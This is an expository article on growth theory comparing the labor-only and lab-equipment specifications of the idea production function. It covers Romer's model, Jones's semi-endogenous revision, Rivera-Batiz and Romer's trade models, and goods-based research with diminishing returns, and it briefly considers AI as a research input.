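# The lab-equipment specification of idea production in growth theory

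## Ideas, research inputs and long-run growth

Growth theory is the branch of economics that studies why output per person rises over decades and centuries. Since about 1990, much of it has traced that rise to new ideas, including designs, recipes, software and methods of production. These models contain an idea production function, an equation that relates the flow of new ideas to research inputs and existing ideas. The research inputs vary between models. In the labor-only specification, new ideas come only from researchers' work and existing ideas. In the lab-equipment specification, research uses output, meaning the same mix of labor, machines and materials that makes ordinary goods. Mixed specifications include research labor and research goods as separate inputs. For most purposes, economists have treated the choice as a matter of convenience, but it matters for forecasts of growth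 in an economy where AI systems do research.

### Nonrivalry and increasing returns

Most inputs to production are rival, which means that one person's use of them keeps others from using them at the same time. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, compares a computer with a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet code once somebody has written it. Ideas are nonrival in this sense, but skills are rival even though they too consist of knowledge. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, gives the example of the ability to add. It belongs to a particular person, who can be in only one place, and training a second person costs as much as training the first, whereas copying a design costs next to nothing.

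Nonrivalry implies increasing returns to scale. In an example from Romer, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, and a factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. The firm can double production by building a second factory and hiring another 100 workers, without designing the drive again. Doubling the rival inputs therefore doubles output. If the firm had also doubled the design work to 20,000 hours, and this had produced a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce three times the original amount of storage. Let A be the stock of ideas, Z all rival inputs and F the production function. Then F(A, 2Z) = 2F(A, Z), so F(2A, 2Z) > 2F(A, Z) if a larger stock of ideas raises output.

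Under perfect competition and constant returns to the rival inputs, a firm that pays workers and owners of capital their marginal products spends all its revenue and has nothing left to pay the inventor. Romer's solution is to give inventors patents, which let them charge more than marginal cost. The inventor of a widget can then stop others from making widgets, but not from reading the patent and learning something that helps with the next invention. Old ideas are therefore a free input to the search for new ones, which is why the stock of ideas, A, appears in the idea production function as well as in the production of goods.

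In the simplest model, output is Y = A·L_Y, where A is the stock of ideas and L_Y is the number of people making goods. If a fixed share of the population makes goods, income per person is proportional to A and grows at the same rate, so explaining growth in living standards means explaining growth in A. Income per person depends on the total stock of ideas rather than ideas per head because everyone can use every idea. Jones usually raises A to a power in this equation, which scales the growth rates below and changes nothing else.

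### The idea production function

A general form that covers most of the literature is

dA/dt = δ·X^λ·A^φ

The left side is the number of new ideas per unit of time. X is the research input, which can be of any kind, and δ is a constant that sets the productivity of research.

The duplication exponent λ gives the percentage rise in new ideas when the research input rises by 1 percent at a given moment. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. But researchers working at the same time may make the same discoveries, in which case λ is below 1.

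The spillover exponent φ describes how the existing stock of ideas affects the search for new ones. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) uses two images for this effect. Later researchers may stand on the shoulders of earlier ones, which makes φ positive, or research may be like fishing in a pond where each catch leaves fewer fish, which makes φ negative. The exponent is the net result of both effects.

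If 1,000 researchers find 2 ideas a year when the stock of ideas is 100, the stock grows at 2 percent a year. If the number of researchers doubles, they find 4 ideas a year with λ = 1 and about 2.8 with λ = 0.5. The table shows what happens for several values of φ if the stock doubles to 200 while the number of researchers stays at 1,000. Its last column gives the number of researchers needed, with λ = 1, to bring growth back to 2 percent.

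| φ | New ideas a year | Growth of the stock | Researchers needed for 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 percent | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 percent | about 1,400 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 percent | 2,000 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 0.25 percent | 8,000 |

With φ = 0.5, a larger stock of ideas still helps researchers find more new ideas than before, but not enough to maintain the percentage growth rate. A constant research input yields steady growth only in the first row, and growth slows for every φ below 1.

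### Romer's case

The labor-only specification sets X = S, where S stands for research labor. Romer's equation is the special case λ = φ = 1:

dA/dt = δ·S·A

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δ·S, which stays constant as long as the number of researchers does. Capital and output eventually grow at the same rate as ideas. Economists call this balanced growth, meaning that each of these quantities grows at a constant rate. They call the growth fully endogenous because it continues with a constant population and its rate depends on choices inside the model. A subsidy that moves people into research permanently raises the growth rate. So does greater patience, since the costs of research come now and the returns later.

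The research input in Romer's model is human capital, measured by education and training, rather than the number of people. An increase in the unskilled labor force has no effect on growth in the model, and Romer concluded that the large populations of China and India were no substitute for trade with the rest of the world. Romer left ordinary labor and capital out of research largely for analytical convenience, as an extreme version of the plausible claim that research is intensive in human capital and knowledge.

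Romer was just as open about assuming φ = 1. Growth can continue without bound because of linearity in A, so unbounded growth is, in the paper's words, "more like an assumption than a result of the model." With a weaker spillover, manufacturing wages would outpace the returns to research, skilled people would leave research, and growth would slow. Romer saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing, and left the question to empirical work.

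### The scale effect and Jones's revision

The empirical problem was with the other term, S. If a fixed share s of a population L does research, the growth rate is δ·s·L, so an economy with twice as many people grows twice as fast, which is known as the scale effect. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, so does the growth rate of income, which would rise from 2 percent to 4 percent in about 70 years. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialized economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified version of Romer's model.

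Figures in Jones's 2004 survey show how far Romer's equation is from the data. Between 1950 and 1993, the number of scientists and engineers doing research in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States rose more than eightfold. Under Romer's equation, growth of 2 percent at the start of that period should have risen to at least 16 percent by the end. But US income per person grew 1.95 percent a year from 1950 to 1994, compared with 1.75 percent from 1870 to 1929. Measuring the input as human capital does not solve the problem, because education also rose over those decades. The scale effect fits the longer historical record better. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, notes that Michael Kremer found it consistent with evidence going back to one million B.C., but adds that the same evidence also fits the revised model.

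The revision keeps the equation and lets φ fall below 1. Dividing by A again gives

growth rate of A = δ·S^λ / A^(1−φ)

For this to stay constant, the numerator and the denominator have to grow at the same rate. If researchers increase at rate n, the numerator grows at λn. The denominator grows at (1−φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives the long-run growth rate of the labor-only specification:

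g = λn / (1−φ)

The economy also tends towards this rate. When ideas grow faster than g, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and growth falls; the reverse happens when ideas grow more slowly than g.

With λ = 1, φ = −2 and n = 1 percent, the formula gives growth of 1/3 percent, or about 0.33 percent, a year. The last row of the table leads to the same number. Each doubling of the stock requires eight times as many researchers, and a research force growing at 1 percent a year takes about 208 years to multiply by eight. The stock therefore doubles every 208 years, which is a growth rate of about 0.33 percent a year. The example uses φ = −2 because, according to Jones's 2021 paper, aggregate US data roughly fit that value if λ = 1.

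This kind of growth is called semi-endogenous. Ideas still come from deliberate research, but long-run growth needs a growing population or some other growing input. The long-run growth rate, λn/(1−φ), does not depend on the research share s. A research subsidy therefore speeds up growth only temporarily, but it leaves income permanently higher than it would have been. A weaker scale effect remains, because a larger population means a higher level of income per person.

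A long-run growth rate of 0.33 percent seems hard to reconcile with a century and a half of growth near 2 percent. Jones explains the gap with a rough accounting of US growth since the 1950s. Of the 2 percentage points, 0.7 came from a rising share of people in research, 0.5 from more schooling, 0.3 from a better allocation of people and resources, 0.2 from a larger fraction of the population in work, and 0.3 from population growth. The research share, the working share and years of schooling cannot rise forever, so on this reading most of the growth Americans are used to is temporary. The split is approximate because Jones imposes the key parameter instead of estimating it, and the figure for better allocation is admittedly uncertain. But a long transition can look like a steady state even if the exact figures are different.

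How long the transition lasts depends on φ. Jones calculates that an economy whose growth rate starts at 2 percent and eventually falls to 1 percent would close half that gap in 14 years if φ = −2, and in 203 years if φ = 0.8. An economy with φ a little below 1 would therefore behave much as Romer's does for many generations, and the two theories differ sharply only over the very long run. Jones concedes in the 2004 survey that the economics of φ = 0.95 and φ = 1 cannot be very different.

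Several economists, among them Alwyn Young and Pietro Peretto, disliked the conclusion that policy cannot affect long-run growth, and built models that removed the scale effect while keeping φ = 1. In these models, a larger population also develops more product lines. If the number of lines rises in exact proportion to the population, research per line stays constant, and growth again depends on the share of people in research. Jones objected in 1998 that this result requires the proportion to be exact. If product lines grow more slowly than the population, the scale effect on growth returns. If they grow faster, research per line falls and growth ends up proportional to population growth. Fully endogenous growth without the scale effect therefore requires two parameters to take precise values.

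### When growth explodes

Growth is explosive when its rate keeps rising. This happens in Romer's equation when the number of researchers grows, although the stock of ideas remains finite at every date. If the spillover exponent φ is above 1, each idea speeds up the search for the next so much that the stock of ideas becomes infinite at a finite date, even with constant research labor. This takes 1/((φ−1)·g₀) years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate. For φ = 1.5 and initial growth of 2 percent, that is 100 years. Nobody takes the infinity literally, since some limit outside the equation would stop the acceleration first, and estimates of φ from modern data are well below 1.

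A low φ rules out explosive growth only if the research input does not respond to the ideas it produces. Human research labor responds weakly at best. It may even shrink, since women in high-income countries had an average of 1.7 children in 2015 to 2020, too few to keep a population constant without immigration. Jones shows that if the number of researchers falls at a steady rate, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling, whether φ is 1 or less. If ideas now grow at 1 percent a year, researchers decline at 1 percent a year and λ = 1, the ceiling is 2.7 times the current stock with φ = 1, but only 1.59 times with φ = −2.

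### What is the research input?

If AI can do the work of researchers, n no longer depends on population growth. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, research labor that grew at 30 percent a year would give long-run growth of 10 percent for as long as that expansion lasted. Better ideas could also lead to more or better AI researchers, so that research input would respond to research output. Jones and Tonetti (2026) model such a loop, in which automating idea production yields more ideas, which yield more automation. In their scenario of full automation, income becomes infinite in about two centuries. Where people keep some tasks permanently, growth slows in the long run. None of their scenarios produces explosive growth for decades, because the tasks not yet automated hold back the rest. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks weak links and observes that a desktop computer has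 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s but has not made its user 100 million times as productive.

Whether research has a weak link of its own depends on what the research input X is. In *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1990) compare two specifications: a "knowledge-driven" one, which is Romer's equation, and the lab-equipment one, in which oscilloscopes and personal computers are productive in research alongside people. The lecture notes *An Origin of Sustained Growth* describe the difference as one between scarce and reproducible resources. An economy can devote a share of its growing output to research every year, but it cannot manufacture trained people as it does machines.

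While all researchers were human, growth theorists did not need to worry much about the choice between labor-only and lab-equipment specifications. Jones wrote in 2004 that, apart from some technicalities, the results of the labor-only model have exact analogues in a lab-equipment version. AI research labor complicates the comparison because it does the work of labor, but firms obtain it as a product, using chips and electricity. In the labor-only specification, a large enough supply of it would speed up discovery by itself. If experiments also need reactors, microscopes and computing time, a laboratory with a million AI chemists could still be limited by having only ten fume hoods.

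## The specification as Rivera-Batiz and Romer defined it

Rivera-Batiz and Romer set out the lab-equipment specification in a paper about trade, which circulated in 1990 and appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1991. Many economists believed that closer ties between Asia, Europe and North America raised long-run growth, but they had no rigorous model to support the belief. The paper offers two models that differ only in the research equation. Rivera-Batiz and Romer used both because generalizing from only one could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about trade.

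Part of the specification dates back to Romer (1987), *Growth based on increasing returns due to specialization*, which modeled increasing returns from specialization. Aghion and Howitt (2008), in *Product Variety*, explain that an economy can keep accumulating capital without diminishing returns if it keeps widening its range of inputs. The model had no research sector in which firms invent new inputs for profit until Romer added one in 1990.

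### Two research equations

Both models have the same production function for goods:

Y = H^α · L^β · ∫₀^A x(i)^(1−α−β) di

H is human capital, L is unskilled labor and x(i) is the number of machines of type i in use. A is the number of types invented so far, so a new idea is the design of a new type of machine. The integral adds up the contributions of all the types. Because the exponent 1−α−β is below 1, each additional machine of one type adds less than the one before, and a given amount of capital produces more when firms spread it over more types. If α + β = 2/3, doubling the number of types raises output by 59 percent with no additional capital. Factories make machines and consumption goods with the same technology, so making one more machine means making one less unit of consumption goods.

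The research equations are

- knowledge-driven: dA/dt = δ · H_R · A
- lab-equipment: dA/dt = B · H_R^α · L_R^β · ∫₀^A x_R(i)^(1−α−β) di

The subscript R marks inputs used in research rather than manufacturing. The knowledge-driven equation is Romer's and leaves unskilled labor and machines out of research. In the lab-equipment equation, research uses human capital, unskilled labor and machines in the same proportions as manufacturing, and the constant B sets its productivity. Existing designs matter only because they widen the range of equipment. Under this equation, having an oscilloscope helps a laboratory, but knowing its design does not help anyone invent something else. Rivera-Batiz and Romer chose these two equations because they could solve them and each captures something real about research, though they considered neither a complete description.

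### What identical technology implies

The laboratory has the same production function as the factory, multiplied by B, so moving the people and machines that make one unit of goods into the laboratory always yields B designs. The trade-off between goods and designs is therefore a straight line. In the knowledge-driven model it is a curve, because research takes only human capital from the factories and leaves the unskilled workers and machines behind. Each skilled worker who leaves then reduces the output of goods by more than the previous one did.

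Because the trade-off between goods and designs is linear, an economy that produces both must have a patent price of 1/B units of goods, however many designs it already has. If a patent sold for more, firms would move everything into research, and if it sold for less, nobody would do research.

Designs do not become more expensive relative to goods as the economy grows, even though laboratories pay wages and wages rise, because new types of machines raise the productivity of laboratory staff as fast as that of factory staff. The knowledge-driven model needs a separate assumption to get the same result, namely that past ideas make researchers more productive. Gancia and Zilibotti (2005), in *Horizontal Innovation in the Theory of Growth and Development*, show that an idea in that model costs the wage divided by δA. Wages rise in proportion to A, and the knowledge spillover raises researchers'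 productivity in the same proportion, so the cost of an idea stays constant.

The lab-equipment model has no knowledge spillovers. Past ideas help research only through machines, which laboratories rent at a price that includes the patent holder's profit. Acemoglu (2009), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, calls the model a useful benchmark because it minimizes spillovers and other externalities. The market still produces too little research. Patent holders charge more than their machines cost to make, so firms use too few machines, and growth is slower than a social planner would choose.

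The fixed patent price also determines the interest rate. A patent is worth the present value of the rents on its machines, minus the cost of making them. A higher interest rate reduces this value, both because future rents count for less and because firms rent fewer machines when capital is expensive. Only one interest rate makes a patent worth exactly 1/B:

r = Γ · H^α · L^β

Γ is a constant that depends on B, α and β. Technology and the size of the workforce set the return on investment, so neither the growth rate nor the patience of savers appears in this equation. Savers decide how much to invest at that return.

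All types of machines are equally useful, so firms use the same number of each, K/A, where K is the total capital stock. With this substitution, the whole economy reduces to one equation:

C + dK/dt + (1/B) · dA/dt = H^α · L^β · K^(1−α−β) · A^(α+β)

The left side is total output, divided between consumption C, new capital and new designs valued at 1/B each. On the right, the exponents of K and A add up to 1, so with a constant workforce, doubling both capital and designs doubles output. Increasing only one of them would bring diminishing returns, but the economy can make more of both out of its own output. Groth (2015), in *The lab-equipment model*, identifies these constant returns to producible inputs as the reason growth can continue indefinitely without a growing population.

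### Growth and scale

To get the growth rate, Rivera-Batiz and Romer add a standard description of saving. Households accept lower consumption now in return for more later only if the interest rate compensates them:

r = ρ + σ · g

Here ρ measures impatience and σ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. Combining this with the interest rate set by technology gives

g = (Γ · H^α · L^β − ρ) / σ

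With α = β = 1/3, an interest rate of 5 percent, ρ = 1 percent and σ = 2, the economy grows at 2 percent a year. If both kinds of labor double, the interest rate rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), to 7.9 percent, and growth rises to 3.5 percent.

Growth depends on scale, even without knowledge spillovers, because a design is a fixed cost. It costs 1/B regardless of the size of the machine's market, but a larger market yields more profit. Since competition holds the price of patents at 1/B, the extra profit raises the return on saving, and people save more.

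Unskilled workers also contribute to this effect, because L appears in the growth rate, whereas in Romer's model they do not. The earlier conclusion that the large populations of China and India were no substitute for trade therefore depends on the research equation and does not carry over to the lab-equipment model.

In most other respects, the two specifications have similar implications for a closed economy. Aghion and Howitt derive a version with goods as the research input and then one with labor. Growth rises with research productivity, population and patience in both versions. Jones's objection to the scale effect also applies to both.

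### Labor inside the goods

In the lab-equipment model, ideas are made from output, but research still employs people, because human capital (H_R) and unskilled labor (L_R) are both in the research equation. Laboratories and factories use inputs in the same proportions, so a research sector that takes 3 percent of output also takes 3 percent of the economy's human capital, unskilled labor and machines of each type. In an economy with 100 million workers, 3 million would work in research.

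If the population and the research share stay constant, there will still be 3 million research workers a century later, but they will produce more designs each year because they will have many more types of equipment. Romer's researchers also become more productive over time, but they use no equipment and learn from earlier discoveries instead.

The lab-equipment specification assumes that research and manufacturing use the same technology, so a laboratory and a factory need labor in the same proportion to other inputs. In practice, a laboratory may spend most of its budget on scientists, while a chip factory spends most of its budget on machines. To represent this difference, a model has to treat research labor and research goods as separate inputs.

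### The textbook version

Most students meet the specification in a shorter form:

dA/dt = η · R

Workers use a range of intermediate inputs to produce a single final good, which the economy can consume, turn into more intermediate inputs or spend on research. R is the quantity of goods spent on research, and η is the number of designs that one unit of goods yields. Groth traces this version to Romer's 1987 paper, while the lecture notes *An Origin of Sustained Growth* credit Rivera-Batiz and Romer.

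Labor appears only in the production of the final good, so research seems to use no workers. Groth admits that this may look peculiar and defends it as a way to save notation. A fuller version would give every sector both labor and intermediate inputs, with the same technology except for a productivity constant, and would lead to the same conclusions. In the short version, research spending is best thought of as a purchase of goods from the rest of the economy, where the suppliers pay the wages. In Groth's national accounts, the research sector adds no value because its designs are worth exactly what the goods cost.

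The growth rate takes only a few steps to derive. Let γ be the exponent on labor in the production of the final good, and choose units so that each intermediate input sells for one unit of that good. Each patent then earns a profit of γL a year, which gives it a value of γL/r. One unit of goods spent on research yields η designs, and free entry into research means that those designs are worth exactly what they cost, so ηγL/r = 1. The interest rate is therefore ηγL, and growth is

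g = (ηγL − ρ) / σ

Besides the laboratory staff, the short version omits the distinction between skilled and unskilled labor. It also has no durable capital, because the intermediate inputs perish in use, so the economy grows at its long-run rate from the start. Rivera-Batiz and Romer include a capital stock, but they analyze only the balanced growth path, not how an economy reaches it. The textbook laboratories also learn nothing from their own past work or from one another, and no two of them make the same invention. Groth calls the lack of learning within a laboratory a drastic assumption, since innovation is cumulative.

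Acemoglu's comparison with a social planner illustrates how strong the model's assumptions are. A planner would let firms use intermediate inputs at cost instead of at the monopoly price. With γ = 2/3 and the interest rate, impatience and σ from the earlier example, the market economy grows at 2 percent a year and the planner's economy at 12.5 percent. The planner's rate is implausibly high as an estimate of what better policy could achieve, because nothing in the model makes additional research harder.

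### A permanent effect of the research share

Suppose that each existing design supports 100 units of output and that creating a new design takes 150 units. An economy with 1,000 designs produces 100,000 units. If it uses 3 percent of them for research, those 3,000 units create 20 new designs, so the stock of designs and output both grow by 2 percent. When the economy has 2,000 designs, it produces 200,000 units. The same 3 percent is then 6,000 units, which create 40 new designs, so growth is still 2 percent.

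If the economy spends 6 percent from the start, it gets 40 designs in the first year and grows at 4 percent every year. After 35 years, the stock of ideas has doubled with the lower share and almost quadrupled with the higher one. Gancia and Zilibotti write that the economy sustains growth by giving research a constant share of production. In the semi-endogenous version of the labor-only model, by contrast, a higher research share raises growth only temporarily.

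In general, growth in the textbook model is

g = η · s · (Y/A)

where s is the research share. The permanent effect requires both η and Y/A to stay constant. A constant Y/A means that the research budget grows as fast as the stock of ideas. The more questionable assumption is the constant η, which means that the thousandth design costs no more goods than the tenth, and that twice the spending in a given year always buys twice as many designs. If designs became more expensive as they accumulated, growth would slow and a higher share would have only a temporary effect.

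In the notation of the general idea production function, the textbook equation has λ = 1 and φ = 0. With a constant number of researchers, growth slows when φ = 0. Here growth stays constant because the research input is a share of output, and output is proportional to the stock of ideas. This feedback through the research budget replaces the strong knowledge spillover in Romer's equation. It is just as fragile, and Groth calls the condition behind it a hidden knife-edge.

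Rivera-Batiz and Romer assumed that the number of new designs is proportional to research effort because this gave them linear equations. They expected that doubling research effort would actually yield less than twice as many designs, largely because laboratories duplicate one another's work. They also pointed out that growth rates have risen over history, but by much less than either of their models implies.

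### Trade in goods and trade in ideas

The paper's thought experiments begin with two identical economies separated by a barrier that stops goods, people and ideas. If the barrier disappears completely, the combined economy has twice the workforce of each original economy, and growth rises in both models. Rivera-Batiz and Romer then ask whether trade in goods alone would be enough. They assume that nobody can learn about a machine's design by importing it.

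The table applies their formulas to the parameter values used above, with δ chosen so that both models start from 2 percent growth.

| What crosses the border | Growth, knowledge-driven | Growth, lab-equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| Goods | 2 percent | 3.5 percent |
| Goods and ideas | 4.4 percent | 3.5 percent |

In the knowledge-driven model, trade in goods doubles the market for each new machine, which doubles the value of patents and the pay for research. But factories can now use twice as many types of machines, which also doubles skilled workers' pay in manufacturing. Skilled workers therefore have no reason to move between the two, and research continues at the same pace. Trade still makes both countries richer. If they had invented entirely different machines, exchanging half their capital would immediately raise output in each by 59 percent, with α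 + β = 2/3 as before. Growth then returns to its old rate.

Once ideas can cross the border too, each researcher can draw on twice as many designs. This would double growth even if nobody changed jobs. Growth more than doubles because research now pays better than manufacturing and attracts skilled people from the factories.

In the lab-equipment model, trade in goods has the same effect on growth as a complete merger of the two economies. The larger market raises the profit on each patent, and because the price of a patent stays at 1/B, the interest rate has to rise. Communication between researchers adds nothing, because designs are useful only in the form of machines. A government that wanted faster growth would therefore have to open its ports to trade, rather than its communication networks as in the knowledge-driven model.

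Ideas can also cross a border that is closed to goods. In the lab-equipment model, this has no effect. In the knowledge-driven model, the effect depends on how much the two countries' knowledge overlaps. Growth rises to some extent unless their knowledge is identical. Rivera-Batiz and Romer's example is the first overland routes to China in the Middle Ages. Transport was so expensive that trade in goods mattered little, but travelers brought back the principle of the magnetic compass and the formula for gunpowder.

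Rivera-Batiz and Romer explain their results using a more general point about growth models made by Sergio Rebelo. When a single technology produces everything, including the inputs that drive growth, improving that technology raises the growth rate. When those inputs are produced in a separate sector, better technology in the rest of the economy raises only the level of output. Trade in goods works like an improvement in manufacturing, which also improves research in the lab-equipment model but not in the knowledge-driven model. The same reasoning applies to anything else that makes factories more productive.

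Devereux and Lapham (1993), in *The Stability of Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, corrected one of these results by studying how the two economies behave outside balanced growth. They found that when the countries trade goods but do not share ideas, the knowledge-driven model generally ends with one country doing all the research and the other specializing in manufacturing. A small lead in ideas makes a country's researchers more productive, which widens the lead. For countries of equal size, world growth is then higher than it was without trade. The 2 percent figure for trade in goods therefore holds only as long as the two countries remain exactly equal, and trade in goods can raise growth under either specification. The models still differ on flows of ideas, which have a large effect in the knowledge-driven model and none in the lab-equipment model.

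The gains in the table also look large next to the measured effect of new imports. Aghion and Howitt report a study by Broda, Greenfield and Weinstein, who examined trade among 73 countries between 1994 and 2003. In the median developed country, productivity grew by about 2 percent a year, and new varieties of imported goods accounted for only about 0.1 percentage points of that. The estimate excludes new inputs from domestic producers, which are likely to be more numerous in rich countries. It also can't be used to choose between the two research equations, because a wider range of inputs makes factories more productive in both models.

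## Goods-based research with diminishing returns

The original lab-equipment model assumes that twice the research spending always buys twice as many ideas, and that ideas never become more expensive. Neither assumption is essential to the view that research uses output. The general idea production function can take research goods as its input:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^φ, with R = s·Y

R is the flow of research goods, and s is the share of output that the economy spends on research. In the original model, the duplication exponent λ is 1 and the spillover exponent φ is 0.

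Let output be Y = A·L, where L is the population, which grows at rate n. Substituting for R and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = δ·(s·L)^λ / A^(1−φ−λ)

If a share s of the population did research in the labor-only specification, the numerator would be the same, but the denominator would be A^(1−φ). As before, growth is constant when the numerator and the denominator grow at the same rate, which gives a long-run growth rate of

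g = λn / (1−φ−λ)

With λ = 1, φ = −2 and population growth of 1 percent, ideas grow at 0.5 percent a year, compared with 0.33 percent in the labor-only specification.

### The loop from output to research

The extra λ in the denominator comes from a loop in which ideas raise output and part of the additional output goes to research goods, which yield further ideas.

Suppose the population is permanently 1 percent larger than it would have been, again with λ = 1 and φ = −2. The additional people raise output and the research budget by 1 percent, which eventually raises the stock of ideas by λ/(1−φ), or 1/3 percent. In the labor-only specification, the effect ends there. In the goods-based one, 1/3 percent more ideas means 1/3 percent more output and research goods, which yield another 1/9 percent of ideas, then 1/27 percent, and so on, for a total of 1/2 percent. Each round is m = λ/(1−φ)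 times as large as the one before, so the rounds sum to m/(1−m) = λ/(1−φ−λ).

The loop is easy to overlook when the research input is spending. Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, writes long-run growth as λ/(1−φ) times the growth of the research input, which can be either labor or spending. The formula is correct for both, but growth in spending is itself partly a result of new ideas. In the example, spending grows at 1.5 percent a year, 1 percent from population and 0.5 percent from ideas, and ideas contribute that 0.5 percent because the formula gives one third of spending growth. If population growth stopped, spending growth would gradually fall to zero, not just to 0.5 percent, along with the growth in ideas that supports it.

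Research goods therefore grow faster than the population on a balanced growth path, while the number of people in research grows no faster than the population. *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth*, a 2024 working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds this pattern in the data, where the use of non-labor inputs in research has grown much faster than the research workforce.

### Thresholds for steady and explosive growth

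The formula holds only if φ + λ is below 1. The table compares the two specifications with λ = 0.5 and population growth of 1 percent.

| φ | φ + λ | Long-run growth, labor-only | Long-run growth, goods-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.5 | 0.17 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 percent | 1 percent |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.67 percent | 2 percent |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 percent | keeps rising with the population |
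| 0.75 | 1.25 | 2 percent | infinite at a finite date |

When φ + λ is below 1, growth is semi-endogenous. Steady growth requires a growing population, as in Jones's version of the labor-only model, but each percentage point of population growth raises growth by more because higher output funds more research. If the population is constant, growth slows gradually. With φ = 0, growth takes 100 years to fall from 2 percent to 1 percent, twice as long as in the labor-only specification.

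When φ + λ equals 1, the stock of ideas drops out of the equation and the growth rate is δ·(s·L)^λ. Growth is then fully endogenous, since it continues at a steady rate even with a constant population. The scale effect also returns, because the growth rate rises with L. If λ = 0.5 and population instead grows by 1 percent a year, the growth rate would double about every 140 years.

When φ + λ is above 1, growth is explosive even with a constant population, because each round of the loop is larger than the one before. The stock of ideas becomes infinite after 1/((φ+λ−1)·g₀) years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate. With the exponents in the last row and initial growth of 2 percent, this takes 200 years. In the labor-only specification with the same exponents and a constant number of researchers, growth would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent over those 200 years.

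Growth explodes under the labor-only specification only if φ is above 1, so for any φ between 1−λ and 1, it explodes only under the lab-equipment specification. The choice of specification matters much less when φ is well below that range. Jones's rough value for the United States, φ = −2 with λ = 1, gives slow semi-endogenous growth under both.

A shrinking population weakens the feedback loop, since fewer people produce less output for research. With φ = −2, λ = 1, initial growth of 1 percent and a population decline of 1 percent a year, the stock of ideas never exceeds 1.73 times its current level, compared with 1.59 times in the labor-only specification. Population decline can also prevent explosive growth in an economy above the threshold. In the 200-year example, a decline of more than 1 percent a year would keep the stock of ideas below a finite ceiling.

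### Other links between ideas and output

All these results assume that output is proportional to the stock of ideas. If it rises with a power of A instead, so that Y = A^θ·L, then 1 percent more ideas raises the research budget by θ percent, and the growth rate of ideas becomes

g = λn / (1−φ−θλ)

The threshold is now φ + θλ = 1, and income per person grows at θ times g. With λ = 0.5, explosive growth requires φ above 0.75 if θ is 0.5, but only above 0 if θ is 2. In the labor-only specification, θ changes income growth but leaves the threshold at φ = 1, because output does not feed back into research.

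Ordinary capital, such as factories and vehicles, strengthens the loop. Suppose that Y = A^θ·K^α·L^(1−α), where K is the capital stock, and that the economy invests a constant share of output. More ideas then raise output, and part of the extra output becomes capital, which raises output again. In the long run, output per person rises with A^(θ/(1−α)), so θ/(1−α) replaces θ in the formula. If θ = 1, α = 1/3 and λ = 0.5, this exponent is 1.5, and the threshold for φ falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

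Rivera-Batiz and Romer's model is exactly at the threshold. When α = β = 1/3, the exponents on ideas and capital are 2/3 and 1/3, so the power is 1. With λ = 1 and φ = 0, the sum is also 1.

### A permanent rise in the research share

Suppose the economy permanently doubles s, the share of output that it spends on research. When φ + λ is below 1 and the population grows, the stock of ideas on the balanced growth path is proportional to (s·L)^(λ/(1−φ−λ)). Doubling s therefore multiplies the stock by a fixed factor and leaves long-run growth unchanged. With λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.25, the growth rate jumps from 2 percent to 2.8 percent and then gradually returns to 2 percent. The economy ends up with four times as many ideas as it would have had otherwise. In the labor-only specification, doubling the share of people in research would give it only 1.6 times as many.

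With φ + λ equal to 1, the rise in growth from 2 percent to 2.8 percent is permanent. The effect is smaller than in the original model, where doubling the share doubles growth, because λ is 0.5 instead of 1. With φ + λ = 1.25 and a constant population, the same policy makes the stock of ideas infinite after 141 years instead of 200.

A rising research share can hide these differences for a long time. Herzer points out that growth can be constant while research intensity rises, for instance because of better education or access to foreign markets. In the goods-based specification, this adds the growth rate of s to n in the formula. With λ = 1, φ = −2, population growth of 1 percent and a share that rises by 2 percent a year, ideas grow at 1.5 percent a year. Once the share stops rising, growth falls towards 0.5 percent. The share's rise has to stop eventually, because at that rate a share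 that started at 3 percent would take up all output after about 175 years.

### Research goods and research capital

R is a flow, consisting of what laboratories buy in a given year. If they buy nothing, the equation yields no new ideas that year. But real laboratories use much of their equipment for years after buying it. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, argue that research depends on a stock of research capital, which investment builds up over many years. Their examples include computing facilities, the Very Large Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider.

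If K_R is the stock of research capital, I_R the yearly investment in it and d the rate at which it depreciates, then

dK_R/dt = I_R − d·K_R

Growiec and colleagues assume that research capital depreciates at 15 percent a year. This rate is higher than for capital in general because research uses fewer buildings and more equipment, which wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. If a country stopped investing, it would have 85 percent of its research capital left after one year and 44 percent after five. Some estimates put depreciation above 30 percent, in which case less than 17 percent would remain after five years.

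Over long periods, the distinction has little effect on growth. If investment in research capital is a constant share of output, the stock eventually grows as fast as output. Replacing R with K_R then gives the same long-run growth rate and the same thresholds. Using the stock mainly makes research respond more slowly to a change in spending.

More importantly, R in the lab-equipment specification also covers laboratory staff, while research capital consists only of equipment. A model that uses research capital must therefore include researchers as a separate input, which makes it a mixed specification.

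### Growiec's dual engine

In *R&D Capital*, Growiec (2022) uses a stock of research capital to argue that growth can continue without a growing population. In this account, research requires skilled work and dedicated equipment, and it produces labor-augmenting ideas, which raise output as a larger workforce would. Research and the accumulation of research capital form a "dual engine" that can sustain balanced growth even under decreasing returns.

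A simple equation shows how this can work:

dA/dt = δ·K_R^β·S^γ·A^φ

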